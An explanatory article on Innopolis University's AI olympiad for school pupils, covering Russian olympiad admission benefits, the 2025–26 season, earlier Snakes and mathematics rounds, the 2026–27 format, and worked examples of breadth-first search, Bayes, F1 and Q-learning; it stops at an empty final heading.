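# The Innopolis Open Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, March 2026

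## How Russian school olympiads work and what Innopolis Open is

Innopolis University, in the Russian republic of Tatarstan, runs a yearly artificial intelligence contest for school pupils and held the final of the 2025–26 season in March 2026. More than 900 pupils entered that season and 60 reached the final, according to the organisers' release *ИТ-холдинг Т1 и Университет Иннополис проведут олимпиаду по ИИ для школьников* on the Samara news site Время.

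### Olympiads, rounds and diplomas

In Russia an olympiad is a contest in a school subject or a related field, with problems much harder than those in ordinary lessons. The tradition is more than 70 years old, according to Viktor Sadovnichy, rector of Moscow State University (quoted in Агранович, 2026, *Ректор МГУ Виктор Садовничий*). The largest contest is the All-Russian School Olympiad, which the state organises in 24 subjects and millions of pupils enter each year. More than 9,000 pupils took part in last season's final stage, and over 4,000 of them received diplomas (Учительская газета, 2026, *Стартует новый сезон всероссийской олимпиады школьников*).

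Innopolis Open is one of dozens of other olympiads run by universities and other bodies. A field of 900 is much smaller than the state olympiad's, but the state olympiad begins in pupils' own schools, where entering takes little effort. A university's contest mostly attracts pupils who sought it out.

An olympiad of this kind usually starts online and ends with an in-person final. Anyone who registers can take the first qualifying round at home, the organisers invite those with enough points to go further, and the final decides who gets diplomas. One olympiad may cover several subjects, known as profiles, each with its own rounds, tasks and diplomas, and the profiles can select their finalists differently. Innopolis University's page for the 2024–25 season describes two qualifying rounds in mathematics, each with six problems and lasting four hours. Pupils could take one or both, and their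 better result counted towards a place in the final. Cyber security had an individual online round, then a round in teams of five for those with enough points, then a final on campus. The AI profile also requires pupils to qualify from each round for the next, so a poor first round eliminates them, whereas in mathematics they could try again in the second.

Pupils who do well in the final become either winners, who receive first-degree diplomas, or prize-winners, who receive second- or third-degree diplomas. There can be several winners in the same profile and year.

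### The Council list

For pupils near the end of school, an olympiad diploma is useful mainly for university admission. Applicants normally get in through the Unified State Exam, the national school-leaving exam, which is marked out of 100 in each subject. Universities rank applicants by their total marks in the subjects a course requires.

Olympiad results can let applicants bypass this ranking or place higher in it. Federal law lets winners and prize-winners of the state olympiad's final stage enter without exams. Тамбовский государственный университет's *Информация о предоставляемых поступающим особых правах и преимуществах* cites Article 71 of Law 273-FZ for this right. A diploma from a university's own olympiad carries such benefits only if the olympiad is on the Council list.

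The list is named after the Russian Council of School Olympiads, which Sadovnichy chairs. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education approves the list by order each year. The order for 2026/27 covers 60 olympiads and assigns them levels from I (the highest) to III, according to РИА Новости's *Утвержден список олимпиад для школьников на 2026/27 учебный год* (2026). The Ministry of Education, a separate body responsible for schools, agreed to the list and the levels.

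*Перечень олимпиад школьников, результаты которых предоставляют особые права и преимущества* (КемГУ, 2025), Kemerovo State University's copy of the 2024/25 list, gives each olympiad's full name, organiser, profile and level, along with the school subject or group of university courses that the profile matches. Because levels are listed by profile, a single olympiad can have different levels in different profiles, as Innopolis Open does. The value of a diploma therefore depends on the profile and the year as well as the olympiad.

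### From a diploma to a university place

The list only makes a diploma eligible. Each university then decides what to give for it, and most of the detail sits in the universities' own admission rules. Siberian Federal University, in Krasnoyarsk, sets its rules out as a table, СФУ's *Особые права и особые преимущества победителям и призерам заключительного этапа перечневых олимпиад*. An applicant with a diploma would work through it like this:

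1. Find the olympiad, the profile and the school year. The first olympiad in the table has five school years against it, from 2021/22 to 2025/26, so a diploma keeps its value for some time.
2. Check the grade. The university counts only diplomas from grades 10 and 11, the last two years of Russian school.
3. Find the courses that match the profile. A diploma in programming would do nothing for an applicant to a law course.
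4. Read off the benefit. The table has one column for winners and another for prize-winners, and the entry is either admission without entrance exams or a smaller advantage, in practice 100 exam points.
5. Confirm the diploma with at least 75 points in the matching subject.

The last step means that applicants granted "admission without entrance exams" still have to sit the Unified State Exam and do well in one subject, but they do not compete on total marks.

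The 100-point benefit is weaker. The university counts the applicant's score in the matching subject as 100, but the applicant still competes with everyone else. Suppose a course requires mathematics, informatics and Russian, and a pupil with an informatics diploma scores 80, 78 and 85, for a total of 243. Replacing the 78 with 100 raises the total to 265, which is a large gain on a popular course but doesn't guarantee a place. The benefit adds at most 25 points, because the pupil needs at least 75 in the subject to use the diploma.

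Universities also decide which subject a diploma counts towards. НИУ ВШЭ's *Соотнесение предметов, по которым проводятся всероссийская олимпиада школьников*, a table from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow for 2025 admissions, counts a result in the state astronomy olympiad as 100 points in physics. Universities match diplomas from the Council list to subjects in the same way. A university can also refuse a whole level, so the organisers of the Innopolis AI contest promise entry without exams only at universities that accept level III results. Innopolis University is one of these, and in the September 2026 release it offered such entry to both winners and prize-winners.

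That offer came just before the national rules changed. Until then, universities could admit both winners and prize-winners without exams, and diplomas from grades 8 and 9 could count, though Siberian Federal University chose not to count them. In early December 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a law changing this. Winners keep entry without exams, but prize-winners can get at most 100 points in the profile's subject, according to Куликова's *Совет Федерации одобрил новые правила приема олимпиадников в вузы*. The change covers only contests on the Council list, according to РИА Новости's *В Минпросвещения разъяснили правила приема победителей олимпиад в вузы* (2026), so the state olympiad's privileges are unchanged.

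Толстикова (2026) reports in *Как изменится поступление в вузы для победителей и призеров олимпиад* that the new rules apply to olympiads from the 2026/27 school year. Diplomas from the March 2026 final should therefore keep the older, more generous terms. The separate limit on grades is in the science ministry's draft admission rules for 2027/28, which Агранович describes. Those rules would count only diplomas from grades 10 and 11.

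The underlying complaint is about state-funded places, because universities enrolled diploma holders first. BFM.ru's *Поступать в вузы без экзаменов смогут только победители школьных олимпиад* reports that even applicants with the maximum exam score could then miss a funded place. *Список олимпиад, дававших право на приоритетное поступление в вуз, сокращен* (Шафирко, 2026) reports that Elena Yampolskaya, an adviser to the president, welcomed a cut in the Council list from 83 olympiads to 60 and blamed some of the trouble in the 2026 admissions round on the large number of diploma holders.

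Opponents of the cut say that for gifted pupils far from the big cities, an olympiad is often their only real chance of getting into the university they want. This argument has some merit for a contest like Innopolis Open, which is free and online until the final. A pupil from a remote town who wins a second-degree diploma in 2027 will gain up to 25 points, whereas a year earlier the same diploma could have secured a place outright.

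### Innopolis University and its olympiad

Innopolis University is a small, young university that specialises in information technology. Its campus is at 1 Universitetskaya Street in Innopolis, a separate town near Kazan, the capital of Tatarstan, though people often place the university in Kazan itself.

Innopolis University has held Innopolis Open since 2015, at first without artificial intelligence. The university's *Innopolis Open Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the AI contest's first season, presents AI as a new addition to computer science, mathematics, information security and robotics. The page abbreviates the contest's name to IOAI, which is now the abbreviation for the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, an unrelated worldwide contest between national teams.

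The university says more than 10,000 pupils from 30 countries took part in Innopolis Open each year before AI was added as a subject. If that figure is still roughly right, the 900 AI entrants make up less than a tenth of all participants.

Entry is free and open to pupils in grades 7 to 11, or 12 in countries that have a twelfth grade. A seventh-grader is about 13 years old and several years from university, so for the youngest entrants a diploma is mainly experience and a line on a CV. In 2024–25 the technology company VK helped to write the tasks, and the top five in each profile won consultations with its specialists. The five profiles that season looked like this:

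| Profile | Level on the Council list | What contestants did |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | II | Solved problems in logic, number theory, geometry and similar fields |
| Informatics | II | Devised algorithms and programmed them |
| Cyber security | II | Solved security puzzles, then looked for weaknesses in a test machine |
| Robotics | III | Solved programming problems, then worked in pairs with a robot |
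| Artificial intelligence | None shown | Solved programming and mathematics problems, then a team task |

AI was thus the newest profile and the only one without a level on the university's page. In a release in Время, the organisers put it at level III, the lowest of the three, for the season that opened in autumn 2026. They issued the release nine days before the ministry published its shorter list.

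### Terms from machine learning

Contestants in the AI profile increasingly work with **models**, which are programs that a person fits to examples instead of writing out their rules by hand. A model might, for instance, estimate the price of a flat from its size, age and district.

The **training data** are the examples used to fit the model, here past sales with known prices. Fitting means adjusting the numbers inside the model until its estimates come close to those prices. The **test data** are other sales that are not used in fitting, and contest organisers normally keep their prices secret. A model that only reproduces its training examples will do badly on the test data.

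A **metric** summarises the result as one number, such as the average gap in roubles between the estimated and the real price. Contestants with the same data and the same metric can be ranked directly. The choice of metric can affect the ranking, because an average gap in roubles gives far more weight to errors on expensive flats than an average gap in per cent would.

**Reinforcement learning** trains a program with rewards rather than a table of right answers. The program tries actions, such as moves in a game, gets a reward when the outcome is good, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought more reward.

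## The 2025–26 season and the March 2026 final

The 2025–26 contest had 900 participants and 60 finalists, according to the organisers' September 2026 release in Время announcing the next season. No source found so far gives the exact dates, the tasks, the score table or a full list of winners, so the seasons before and after are the best guide to how this one ran.

### Entry and the online rounds

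Pupils in grades 7 to 11 could almost certainly enter in 2025–26, because the university accepted those grades in 2024–25 and again for 2026–27. It is less clear whether older students could. The organisers invited first- and second-year vocational college students for 2026–27, but they described the 2025–26 participants simply as school pupils.

The neighbouring seasons each have a first online round in November, a second in January and a final in March. The 2025–26 season probably had the same three stages.

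In 2024–25 the AI and robotics profiles shared a first round, and Innopolis University let pupils continue into the second rounds of both. If the organisers kept this arrangement for 2025–26, some of the 900 entrants may have been robotics contestants who were also trying AI, or who never meant to go further in it.

### From 900 entrants to 60 finalists

The 900 pupils are the total for the whole season, and nearly all of them took part only from home. Sixty, or about one in fifteen, reached the March final.

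The number of pupils who reached the second round is unknown. If the two online rounds were equally selective, each let through roughly one pupil in four, and about 230 pupils sat the second. The real split could be quite different, because free online contests tend to attract people who register on impulse. If the first round removed most of them, the second would have had a smaller and stronger field.

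For the same reason, the figure of one in fifteen probably overstates how hard it was for a serious entrant to reach the final. The organisers wrote that more than 900 pupils "took part", which could mean that they registered, opened the problems or submitted an answer. If a third of them did no real work, about one in ten of the rest reached the final.

In 2024–25 pupils took the second AI round in teams, so reaching the final depended partly on teammates. If the 2025–26 season used the same format, the 60 finalists were not necessarily the 60 best individual entrants.

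### The final

The final most likely took place on the university's campus in Innopolis. The university described the last stage of its olympiads as face-to-face in 2024–25, and the organisers planned to hold the March 2027 AI final on campus. The 2025 final ran from 14 to 17 March.

The tasks in the 2026 final are harder to guess because the contest was changing. The 2025 final began with individual programming problems and moved on to a team task, while the organisers promised model training and reinforcement learning for 2027. The March 2026 final could have followed either format or mixed the two. A diploma from the older format is mostly evidence that a pupil is good at algorithms and works well with others. A diploma from the newer one would also be evidence that the pupil can fit a model to data and judge the result, which is closer to the daily work of people in the field.

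### Diplomas and other awards

Alexander Zakharov of Orekhovo-Zuevo, a town in the Moscow region, was among the prize-winners, though no official results list has turned up to confirm this. It is not known whether his diploma is second or third degree.

The number of diplomas is also missing. Council-list olympiads have to keep diploma holders below a set share of the finalists, but the percentage in force in March 2026 is unconfirmed. A cap of a quarter would allow at most 15 diplomas for 60 finalists, and a cap of a third would allow 20. The final stage of the state olympiad gave diplomas to a larger share of its finalists last season, and at that rate about 27 of 60 would receive one.

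Even at that generous rate, only about one entrant in 33 would have earned a diploma. With 15 diplomas, it would be one in 60. Among finalists, the share would be between one in four and nearly one in two, so most of the selection happened online, before the final in Innopolis.

Finalists who missed a diploma may still have benefited. Diana Vigerina, who heads the university's department of educational prospects, said in the September release that finalists receive extra points in the university's grant competition and that those who enrol get a one-off payment of 50,000 to 75,000 roubles. She was speaking at the launch of the new season, and the March 2026 finalists may not have had the same terms.

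The 2024–25 awards were more modest for anyone not applying to Innopolis University. Winners and prize-winners received branded goods, gifts from the university and VK Education, points in an online service called "Другое дело", and admission bonuses at the university.

### Which level the diploma had

The evidence on whether the AI profile was on the Council list for 2025–26 is indirect. The profile had no level on the university's 2024–25 page and level III in the September 2026 release, so it seems to have gained one in between.

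The timing of the release suggests that this had happened by the March final. The organisers probably took level III from the 2025/26 list, the last one in force. The 2026/27 list was not yet out, though they could have taken the level from a draft of it or simply expected it. The March 2026 diplomas are therefore probably level III, but there is a real chance that this is wrong. A diploma holder should check the AI row of the 2025/26 list before relying on it.

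If the profile was not listed, the diploma might still have earned its holder a bonus at Innopolis University, but an admissions office in another city could have ignored it.

### What a level III diploma could do

If the profile was at level III, a pupil who was in grade 11 in March 2026 could use the diploma that summer, and one in grade 10 can use it in 2027. Both should come under the older terms. Pupils in grade 9 or below will apply in 2028 at the earliest, and if the ministry keeps the grade limit in its draft rules, a ninth-grader's level III diploma from March 2026 will bring no national admission benefit.

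The benefit also varies with the course. Siberian Federal University offers a useful comparison in its 2026 admission table, where it sets out what it gives for a different contest in the same subject, the All-Russian AI Olympiad. Winners and prize-winners can both enter without exams, but only on courses in three areas:

- mathematics and computer science
- informatics and computing
- information security

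The same university is more flexible with informatics diplomas from the olympiads it lists. It generally offers their holders entry without exams to any course that has informatics among its entrance subjects, except for two engineering courses, where the diploma counts as 100 points.

If universities treat the Innopolis profiles similarly, a pupil who is good at both subjects and wants the widest choice of courses would do better with an informatics diploma. The Innopolis informatics profile also had the higher level, II, in 2024–25. An AI diploma suits a pupil who has already settled on computing, but is of little use to one who might prefer a course such as economics.

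If Siberian Federal University keeps its five-year window, a March 2026 diploma would count there until 2030. Most holders will start university long before then, so the window mainly helps those who start late.

### How international the contest was

The organisers call the contest the International Olympiad of Innopolis in Artificial Intelligence. Pupils from other countries can enter, and the university has an English-language page for them. No count of foreign entrants or finalists in the 2025–26 AI contest was found, so it is unclear how many of the 60 finalists, if any, came from abroad.

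The larger figures, such as the university's 30 countries, don't settle this because they cover all Innopolis Open subjects together. *Справка о Международной олимпиаде Innopolis Open*, a background note from around 2022, reports more than 61,000 participants from 80 Russian regions over eight years. That is good evidence of reach within Russia, since 80 regions is most of the country. The total averages about 7,600 pupils a year, while the university has claimed 10,000 a year from all countries. Subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a reliable estimate of foreign entrants, because the two figures cover different periods and the olympiad may have grown or shrunk between them.

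The likely need to travel to Innopolis is a reason to expect few foreigners in the AI final. For the 2025 informatics final, the university arranged venues in several places in Russia and abroad and let pupils in other countries take part online, but its description of that year's AI final mentions neither option. Without them, a finalist from abroad would have had to make the trip for a contest lasting several days, which is a lot to ask of a school pupil and their family. The online rounds required no travel, so the 900 entrants were probably a more international group than the 60 finalists.

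## Earlier seasons: a game-playing contest and a mathematics-based one

Innopolis University held every round of the AI contest's first season, 2020–21, online, including the final. Finalists wrote programs that played a computer game. In 2024–25, pupils reached the final through programming exercises and a team round in mathematics.

### The 2020–21 season

Innopolis University billed the new contest as Russia's first olympiad for pupils and students in the "AI Cup" format, in which contestants write programs that compete. It was open to pupils in grades 9 to 11 and first- and second-year college students. Everyone who registered got a free online course in AI.

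On 14 December 2020, the Barcelona School of Informatics posted a notice from Innopolis University, so the organisers were looking for entrants well outside Russia. According to the notice, the course taught students to write a game-playing program, solve problems by search and apply more complex algorithms to industrial problems.

The first round, on 22 November 2020, was for school pupils only. College students went straight to the second round, a set of practical tasks that began on 1 December. According to the notice, this round would end on 31 December and the final would run from 8 to 10 January, but the university later extended the round to 17 January and moved the final to 31 January and 6–7 February 2021. Contestants had almost seven weeks to practise at home.

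The notice described a first round of olympiad programming problems "using machine learning", followed by a contest to write a strategy for a game character in limited time. The second part is easier to check because the university published the final's game task, which did not require machine learning, along with a solution.

### The rules of Snakes

The game was a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake around a board, and the snake grows by one cell whenever it eats an apple. The snake can't stop, and it loses if it hits a wall or either snake's body.

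*Snakes AI Competition 2020 and 2021 Report* (Brown, Pires de Araújo and Grichshenko, 2021) explains that Innopolis University students had already built a version of the game in a first-year programming course in 2019. The university then used the game in an international competition at an academic conference on games. Pires de Araújo and Grichshenko also sat on the olympiad's scientific committee, which probably explains why the pupils got a similar game.

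Innopolis University's *IOAI20. Финал. Проектный тур*, in which IOAI still means the Innopolis contest, gives the rules for pupils. Two snakes moved one cell per tick on a 14-by-14 board, for at most 180 ticks. Each apple earned a point. A program lost if it crashed, took more than a second to choose a move, or returned anything other than one of the four directions.

Contestants received the task on the first of two days. They could use the internet and any code libraries they had prepared, but they couldn't get help from a coach or anyone else. That evening the jury ran a trial tournament in which every program played every other, and gave contestants the detailed results. They could spend the second day fixing any problems in their programs.

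The Snakes leaderboard on the contest's website has ten entrants, with scores of 25, 23, 21, 15, 15, 12, 10, 6, 3 and 3. The site doesn't explain the scores, but they fit a single round robin with three points for a win and one for a draw. Ten programs would play 45 games, for a total of 135 points if there were no draws. The scores add up to 133, so two games would have been draws, each giving out two points instead of three. On this reading, the top program won eight games and drew one, the runner-up won seven and drew two, and neither lost.

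If that is right, the difference between first and second place was one game that ended in a draw rather than a win. That is weak evidence that the top program was better, because the apples appear at random. The university's own competition ran each pairing three times in 2020 and 30 times in 2021 to reduce the effect of luck, according to Brown and colleagues.

### How a program chooses a move

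At the start of each tick, the contest system gives the program the cells of its own snake, the cells of the opponent's snake, the size of the board and the position of the apple. The program replies with a direction.

*Snake Game AI*, a beginner's tutorial for the university's version of the game, builds a simple program in stages. The first version always moves up, and the second picks a direction at random. The third lists all four directions, removes the one that leads backwards and any that lead off the board or into a snake's body, and takes the first one remaining. This program can survive for a while, but it eats apples only by chance.

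A program can use **breadth-first search** to plan a route to the apple. The search starts from the snake's head and finds every free cell one move away, then every new free cell two moves away, and so on until it reaches the apple. Because it checks nearer cells before farther ones, the first route it finds is as short as possible.

The small board below is an illustration, not a position from the contest. White has four cells and Black has three. The numbers show how many moves White's head needs to reach each cell if nothing else on the board moves. The search stops at the apple, so some cells have no number.

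| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **2** | 2 | 1 | Black tail | Apple | |
| **3** | 1 | White head | Black body | | |
| **4** | 2 | White body | Black head | | |
| **5** | White tail | White body | | | |

White's head is on b3. Black's body blocks c3 and White's own blocks b4, so the search first finds b2 and a3. From those it reaches b1, a2 and a4, then a1 and c1, then d1. The apple on d2 is next to d1, so White's route takes five moves: b2, b1, c1, d1, d2.

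But the snakes move, and Black is too far from the apple to eat it on the next tick, so its tail will certainly leave c2. A program that allows for this finds the route b2, c2, d2 for White, which takes three moves instead of five.

Black can also reach the apple in three moves, through d4 and d3. If both snakes go for the apple, their heads will meet on d2 on the third tick. In the university's own competition, the longer snake wins a head-on collision, and snakes of equal length draw. White is longer, so it can carry on and Black should turn away. If Black were longer, the same route would lose White the game. A program therefore has to consider the opponent's replies as well as its own path.

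The solution that Innopolis University printed with the task handles all this quite simply:

1. It groups the free cells into connected areas, using breadth-first search to fill each one.
2. It rejects moves into an area with fewer cells than its own snake has, because the snake could get stuck there.
3. Of the remaining moves, it picks the one that ends nearest to the apple.
4. It predicts the opponent's move in the same way. If both snakes would enter the same cell, the longer one goes ahead and the shorter one looks for another move.

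On the small board, all 18 free cells form one area, so the second step rejects nothing. The program goes to b2, c2 and then d2 without searching for a full route. It can do worse in other positions, because "nearest" in the third step ignores any snake bodies in the way. If an apple were behind a long snake, the program might head straight for the snake and turn aside only on reaching it.

The solution looks only one move ahead, and stronger programs look further. A snake has at most three directions that don't lead back into its own neck, so two snakes have up to nine combinations of moves per tick. Over six ticks, that allows more than half a million sequences, a lot to examine in one second.

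According to Brown and colleagues, the best entrants in the university's competition handled this with several standard techniques. With iterative deepening, a program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, so it always has an answer ready when time runs out. Alpha-beta pruning saves work by dropping a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move the program has already examined.

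Even then a program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it needs a way to score unfinished positions. The team that won in 2021, from Eindhoven University of Technology, scored them by combining the snake's length, its distance from the apple and the number of empty cells closer to its snake than to the opponent's. People chose these measures by hand. In principle a program could learn them from thousands of games, but the organisers left neural networks as an idea for future competitions.

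In 2020 the Eindhoven team's program also protected a lead by having its snake circle the apple without eating it, so the opponent couldn't score before time ran out. For 2021 the organisers made an apple move elsewhere if nobody took it within ten seconds. The pupils' rules had no such limit, so a finalist with an early lead could have tried the same tactic.

### What earned marks in the game task

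The trial tournament was a contest between programs, but the marks for the task came from somewhere else. The jury ran each contestant's program against a copy of itself and gave up to 51 marks for how it behaved:

| Marks | What the program had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep moving after the third tick |
| 10 | Avoid its own body in ten games, whenever it had another move |
| 10 | Stay on the board in ten games, whenever it had another move |
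| 10 | Avoid the opponent's body in ten games, whenever it had another move |
| 15 | Eat at least one apple in each of ten games |
| 5 | Trap the opponent in at least three of the ten games |

A contestant got the single mark in the first row for any improvement on the sample program that came with the task. That program moves right for three ticks and then turns back into its own body.

A pupil who rewrote the tutorial's third program in Python, the language the olympiad required, could expect about 31 marks. Adding a reasonable way to reach apples would bring the total to 46. Only the last five marks were for outplaying an opponent. The opponent was a copy of the same program, so a program that was very good at escaping traps might never trap its copy, and would miss these marks.

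So the scoring was better for confirming that a program worked than for finding the best player. That was reasonable for a new contest, because marks for basic competence don't depend on which opponents a pupil faces, and they give beginners something to aim for. The university also let contestants inspect the checking system afterwards and appeal suspected mistakes.

The task rewarded skills that written exams usually don't test. A finalist had to get a complete program running within a strict time limit, study its defeats and improve it overnight. However, a pupil could get full marks with rules written entirely by hand and no knowledge of statistics. Nothing in the published solution, for example, comes from data. Programs like this have long counted as artificial intelligence, but the jury could not tell from the task whether a pupil understood how to train a model.

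### How the format changed

The contest's structure had changed by 2022–23. That season's schedule, posted on the Innopolis Open Telegram channel, lists two individual first-round contests for the AI profile, on 23 October and 20 November 2022, followed by a team round on 28–29 January 2023 and a final on 17–19 March. Robotics and a financial technology profile had their first-round contests on the same two days. The AI contest therefore had a team round and a March final at least two seasons before 2024–25.

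The second round lasted seven weeks in the first season, a weekend in 2023 and three days in 2025. The shorter rounds left enough time to solve a set of problems, but not to learn a new field and build something with it.

In 2024–25 the first round, shared with robotics, ran from 23 November to 8 December. Innopolis University recommended it as practice in recursion, combinatorics and other techniques from competitive programming. Recursion means solving a problem by reducing it to smaller versions of itself. Combinatorics is the mathematics of counting arrangements, which programmers use to judge whether a program can try every possibility in time.

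For example, in "Robots on a chessboard", a task from that season's robotics final on 4 March 2025, contestants had to find the smallest number of robots that can visit every black square of a board within a given number of minutes. To solve it, they had to notice that the black squares fall into two groups and that no robot can cross between them. On an ordinary chessboard each group has 16 squares, and a program that treats all 32 as one group will sometimes answer with too few robots.

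The university described the opening part of both finals as computer science problems similar to those of the shared first round, though the AI final may have had different problems. Neither opening part required a robot or a model, and both tested much the same skills as an informatics olympiad would have.

### The mathematics round

The second round, on 17–19 January 2025, was more specific to AI. Teams solved problems in probability and basic statistics, combinatorics, graphs and elementary analysis.

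Probability matters in AI because a model's answers are rarely certain. The following problem illustrates the kind but is not one of the university's own. Suppose that 1% of people have a certain condition. A test detects 90% of those who have it, but gives a false alarm for 5% of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the condition?

Many people guess about 90%. It's easier to see the answer by imagining 10,000 people:

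- 100 people have the condition, and 90 of them test positive.
- 9,900 people don't have it, and 495 of them test positive anyway.
- In total 585 people test positive, and 90 of those 585 have the condition, which is about 15%.

The same calculation as a formula is known as Bayes' theorem:

P(condition given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

The answer is so low because healthy people outnumber sick people by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false positives than true ones. If the 585 people are tested again and the second test's errors are independent of the first's, about 81 of the 90 sick people and 25 of the 495 healthy ones will test positive twice. Someone with two positive results then has about a 77% chance of having the condition. The second test would add much less if the same harmless quirk in a person's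 blood caused both false alarms.

The example also shows how accuracy can mislead. The test gives the right result for 9,495 of the 10,000 people, or about 95%, but a useless test that always came back negative would be right for 99%. Anyone building a model to detect a rare disease or fraudulent payments faces the same problem, and a pupil who has worked through the arithmetic is less likely to be impressed by a high accuracy figure.

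Elementary analysis, which includes derivatives, is behind the way most models learn. Suppose three flats cost 4, 6 and 11 million roubles, and a very simple model has to give the same estimate, w, for all of them. One way to measure its error is to add up the squares of the gaps:

(w − 4)² + (w − 6)² + (w − 11)²

The derivative of this sum is 6w − 42, which is zero when w = 7. So the best estimate is 7 million, the average of the three prices. A large model has too many adjustable numbers for the problem to be solved in one step like this. Instead, its training program uses derivatives to work out which way to change each number, makes a small change and repeats.

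Graphs are the closest link with the first season. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The Snakes board is a graph in which each cell is a point and lines join neighbouring cells, and breadth-first search works on any graph. A finalist from 2021 would have recognised this part of the round, although the 2025 questions could involve proofs or counting rather than code.

A mathematics round is a better test than Snakes of whether a pupil could understand why a model works or fails, but a poorer test of whether the pupil could build one. Real data have missing values and mistakes, and a pupil can be excellent at probability without ever having dealt with either. The team format also made it harder to judge individual pupils.

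The individual programming problems at the start of the March 2025 final partly made up for this. The university's account of the season doesn't describe the team task that followed, so it may have involved training a model, though the earlier rounds didn't require pupils to do so.

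## The 2026–27 season: training models, and a company as partner

Innopolis University opened the current season of its AI contest on 21 September 2026 together with T1, a large Russian IT company. Their joint release, which Время carried, promises a contest in which pupils train models. Pupils in grades 7 to 11 and first- and second-year vocational college students can enter, from Russia or abroad, and the season has three stages:

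- a first online round on 7–8 November 2026, for everyone who registered by 1 November
- a second online round in January 2027, for those with enough points from the first
- a final on the Innopolis campus in March 2027

The organisers expected about 1,000 entrants, up from about 900 the season before. No results from the November round could be found by early December, so it is unclear whether that many entered or how many pupils will advance to the January round.

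The first round lasted only a weekend, compared with 16 days two years earlier, so pupils who had never trained a model needed to prepare before it began.

### What contestants do

According to the release, contestants write code in Python, train models and analyse the results. The final adds harder tasks, including some in reinforcement learning. Diana Vigerina of Innopolis University said that there is no ready-made algorithm to apply and that contestants choose an approach, work with the data and judge the outcome themselves.

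If the tasks match this description, the contest has changed a lot since 2024–25, when its qualifying rounds tested programming and mathematics. Innopolis University's English-language page still describes the older format, and no sample tasks for the new one have been found.

In most contests of this kind, a contestant sets aside part of the training data, fits several models to the rest and compares them on the part set aside. The contestant then uses the best model to produce answers for the test data, which the organisers score. Contestants who skip the comparison may not discover that their model has memorised the training examples until they see their score.

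### Illustration: scoring a model

The release doesn't list the metrics the jury will use. F1 is a common choice when the thing to be found is rare. This made-up example shows how it works.

A factory has photographs of 100 machine parts, 10 of which are cracked. A model given the photographs flags 10 parts as cracked. Six of them are cracked, and the other 4 are false alarms. The model has therefore missed 4 cracked parts and correctly passed 86 sound ones.

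**Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are right: (6 + 86) / 100 = 92%.

**Precision** is the share of flagged parts that really are cracked: 6 / 10 = 0.6.

**Recall** is the share of cracked parts that the model found: 6 / 10 = 0.6.

**F1** combines the last two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6

A program that always answers "no crack" would be right about 90 parts, so its accuracy is 90%, only two points lower. But its recall is 0 and its F1 is 0. (Its precision is 0 divided by 0, and scorers by convention give such a program an F1 of 0.)

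F1 is stricter than an ordinary average of precision and recall. A program that flags all 100 parts has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. The program is useless, but the ordinary average would give it a respectable 0.55. Its F1 is about 0.18.

Two more models make the choice of metric harder. One flags only 3 parts, all correctly, while the other flags 20, of which 9 are correct.

| Model | Cracks found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
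|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 6 | 4 | 92% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always "no crack" | 0 | 0 | 90% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 3 | 0 | 93% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Eager | 9 | 11 | 88% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The cautious model has the best accuracy of the four, but a contestant who submitted it would lose on F1 to both the first model and the eager one. Those two tie on F1, although the eager model misses one crack and the first misses four. If the parts go into aircraft, the eager model is better, because a crash is much worse than having to check 11 sound parts by hand. F1 doesn't account for how serious the consequences of each error are, so a contestant who has to interpret results needs to consider them too.

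The example also has very few cracked parts. If the first model had found one more, its F1 would have risen from 0.60 to 0.67. On a small test set, a gap of that size between two contestants could easily be luck, so a careful jury would use more data.

### Illustration: one step of Q-learning

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate for every situation and every action it could take there, and corrects one estimate after each move. The release doesn't mention Q-learning by name, so the final may use something else. The correction is:

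Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The symbols mean the following:

- **s** is the state, or the situation the program is in, and **a** is the action it takes.
- **Q(s, a)** is its current estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards.
- **r** is the reward it gets straight after the action.
- **s′** is the state it ends up in, and **max Q(s′, a′)** is the highest estimate for any action a′ available there.
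- **γ** (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- **α** (alpha) is the learning rate, also between 0 and 1, which sets how far the estimate moves in one step.

Take a very simple version of Snakes, the game from the contest's first season, with one snake and one apple. Eating the apple brings 10 points and ends the game. The snake's head is two cells to the left of the apple, and the program moves right. It gets no reward for this, but the apple is now in the next cell, where the program already has an estimate of 10 for moving right again. Its old estimate for the first move was 2. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the update is:

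2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2) = 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5

So the estimate rises from 2 to 5.5, although the move earned nothing. If the program makes the same move in later games, the estimate rises to 7.25, then to about 8.13, and gradually approaches 9. The estimate for a cell three moves from the apple will in turn approach 8.1. Knowledge of the apple spreads backwards in this way, one cell at a time, until the program can find the apple from anywhere on the board.

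With α = 1, the estimate would have jumped to 9 at once. That would be fine here, where nothing is random, but against an unpredictable opponent one lucky game would erase everything the program had learned. The program also has to sometimes try moves that look bad, or it may never discover a better route.

Contestants would probably lose more marks by setting the wrong rewards than by getting the formula wrong. Suppose a pupil worries that the snake keeps dying and adds 2 points for every tick it survives. With γ = 0.9, circling for ever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 points, twice the value of the apple. A well-trained program will then avoid the apple, and the pupil has to work out from its behaviour that the fault is in the rewards rather than the code.

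A table is also unworkable for the real game. On the 14-by-14 board of the 2021 final, the two heads and the apple alone can occupy more than 7 million combinations of cells, before counting the snakes' bodies. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q even for positions that did not come up in training. The network takes much longer to train, which matters in a final lasting a few days.

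### The summer school

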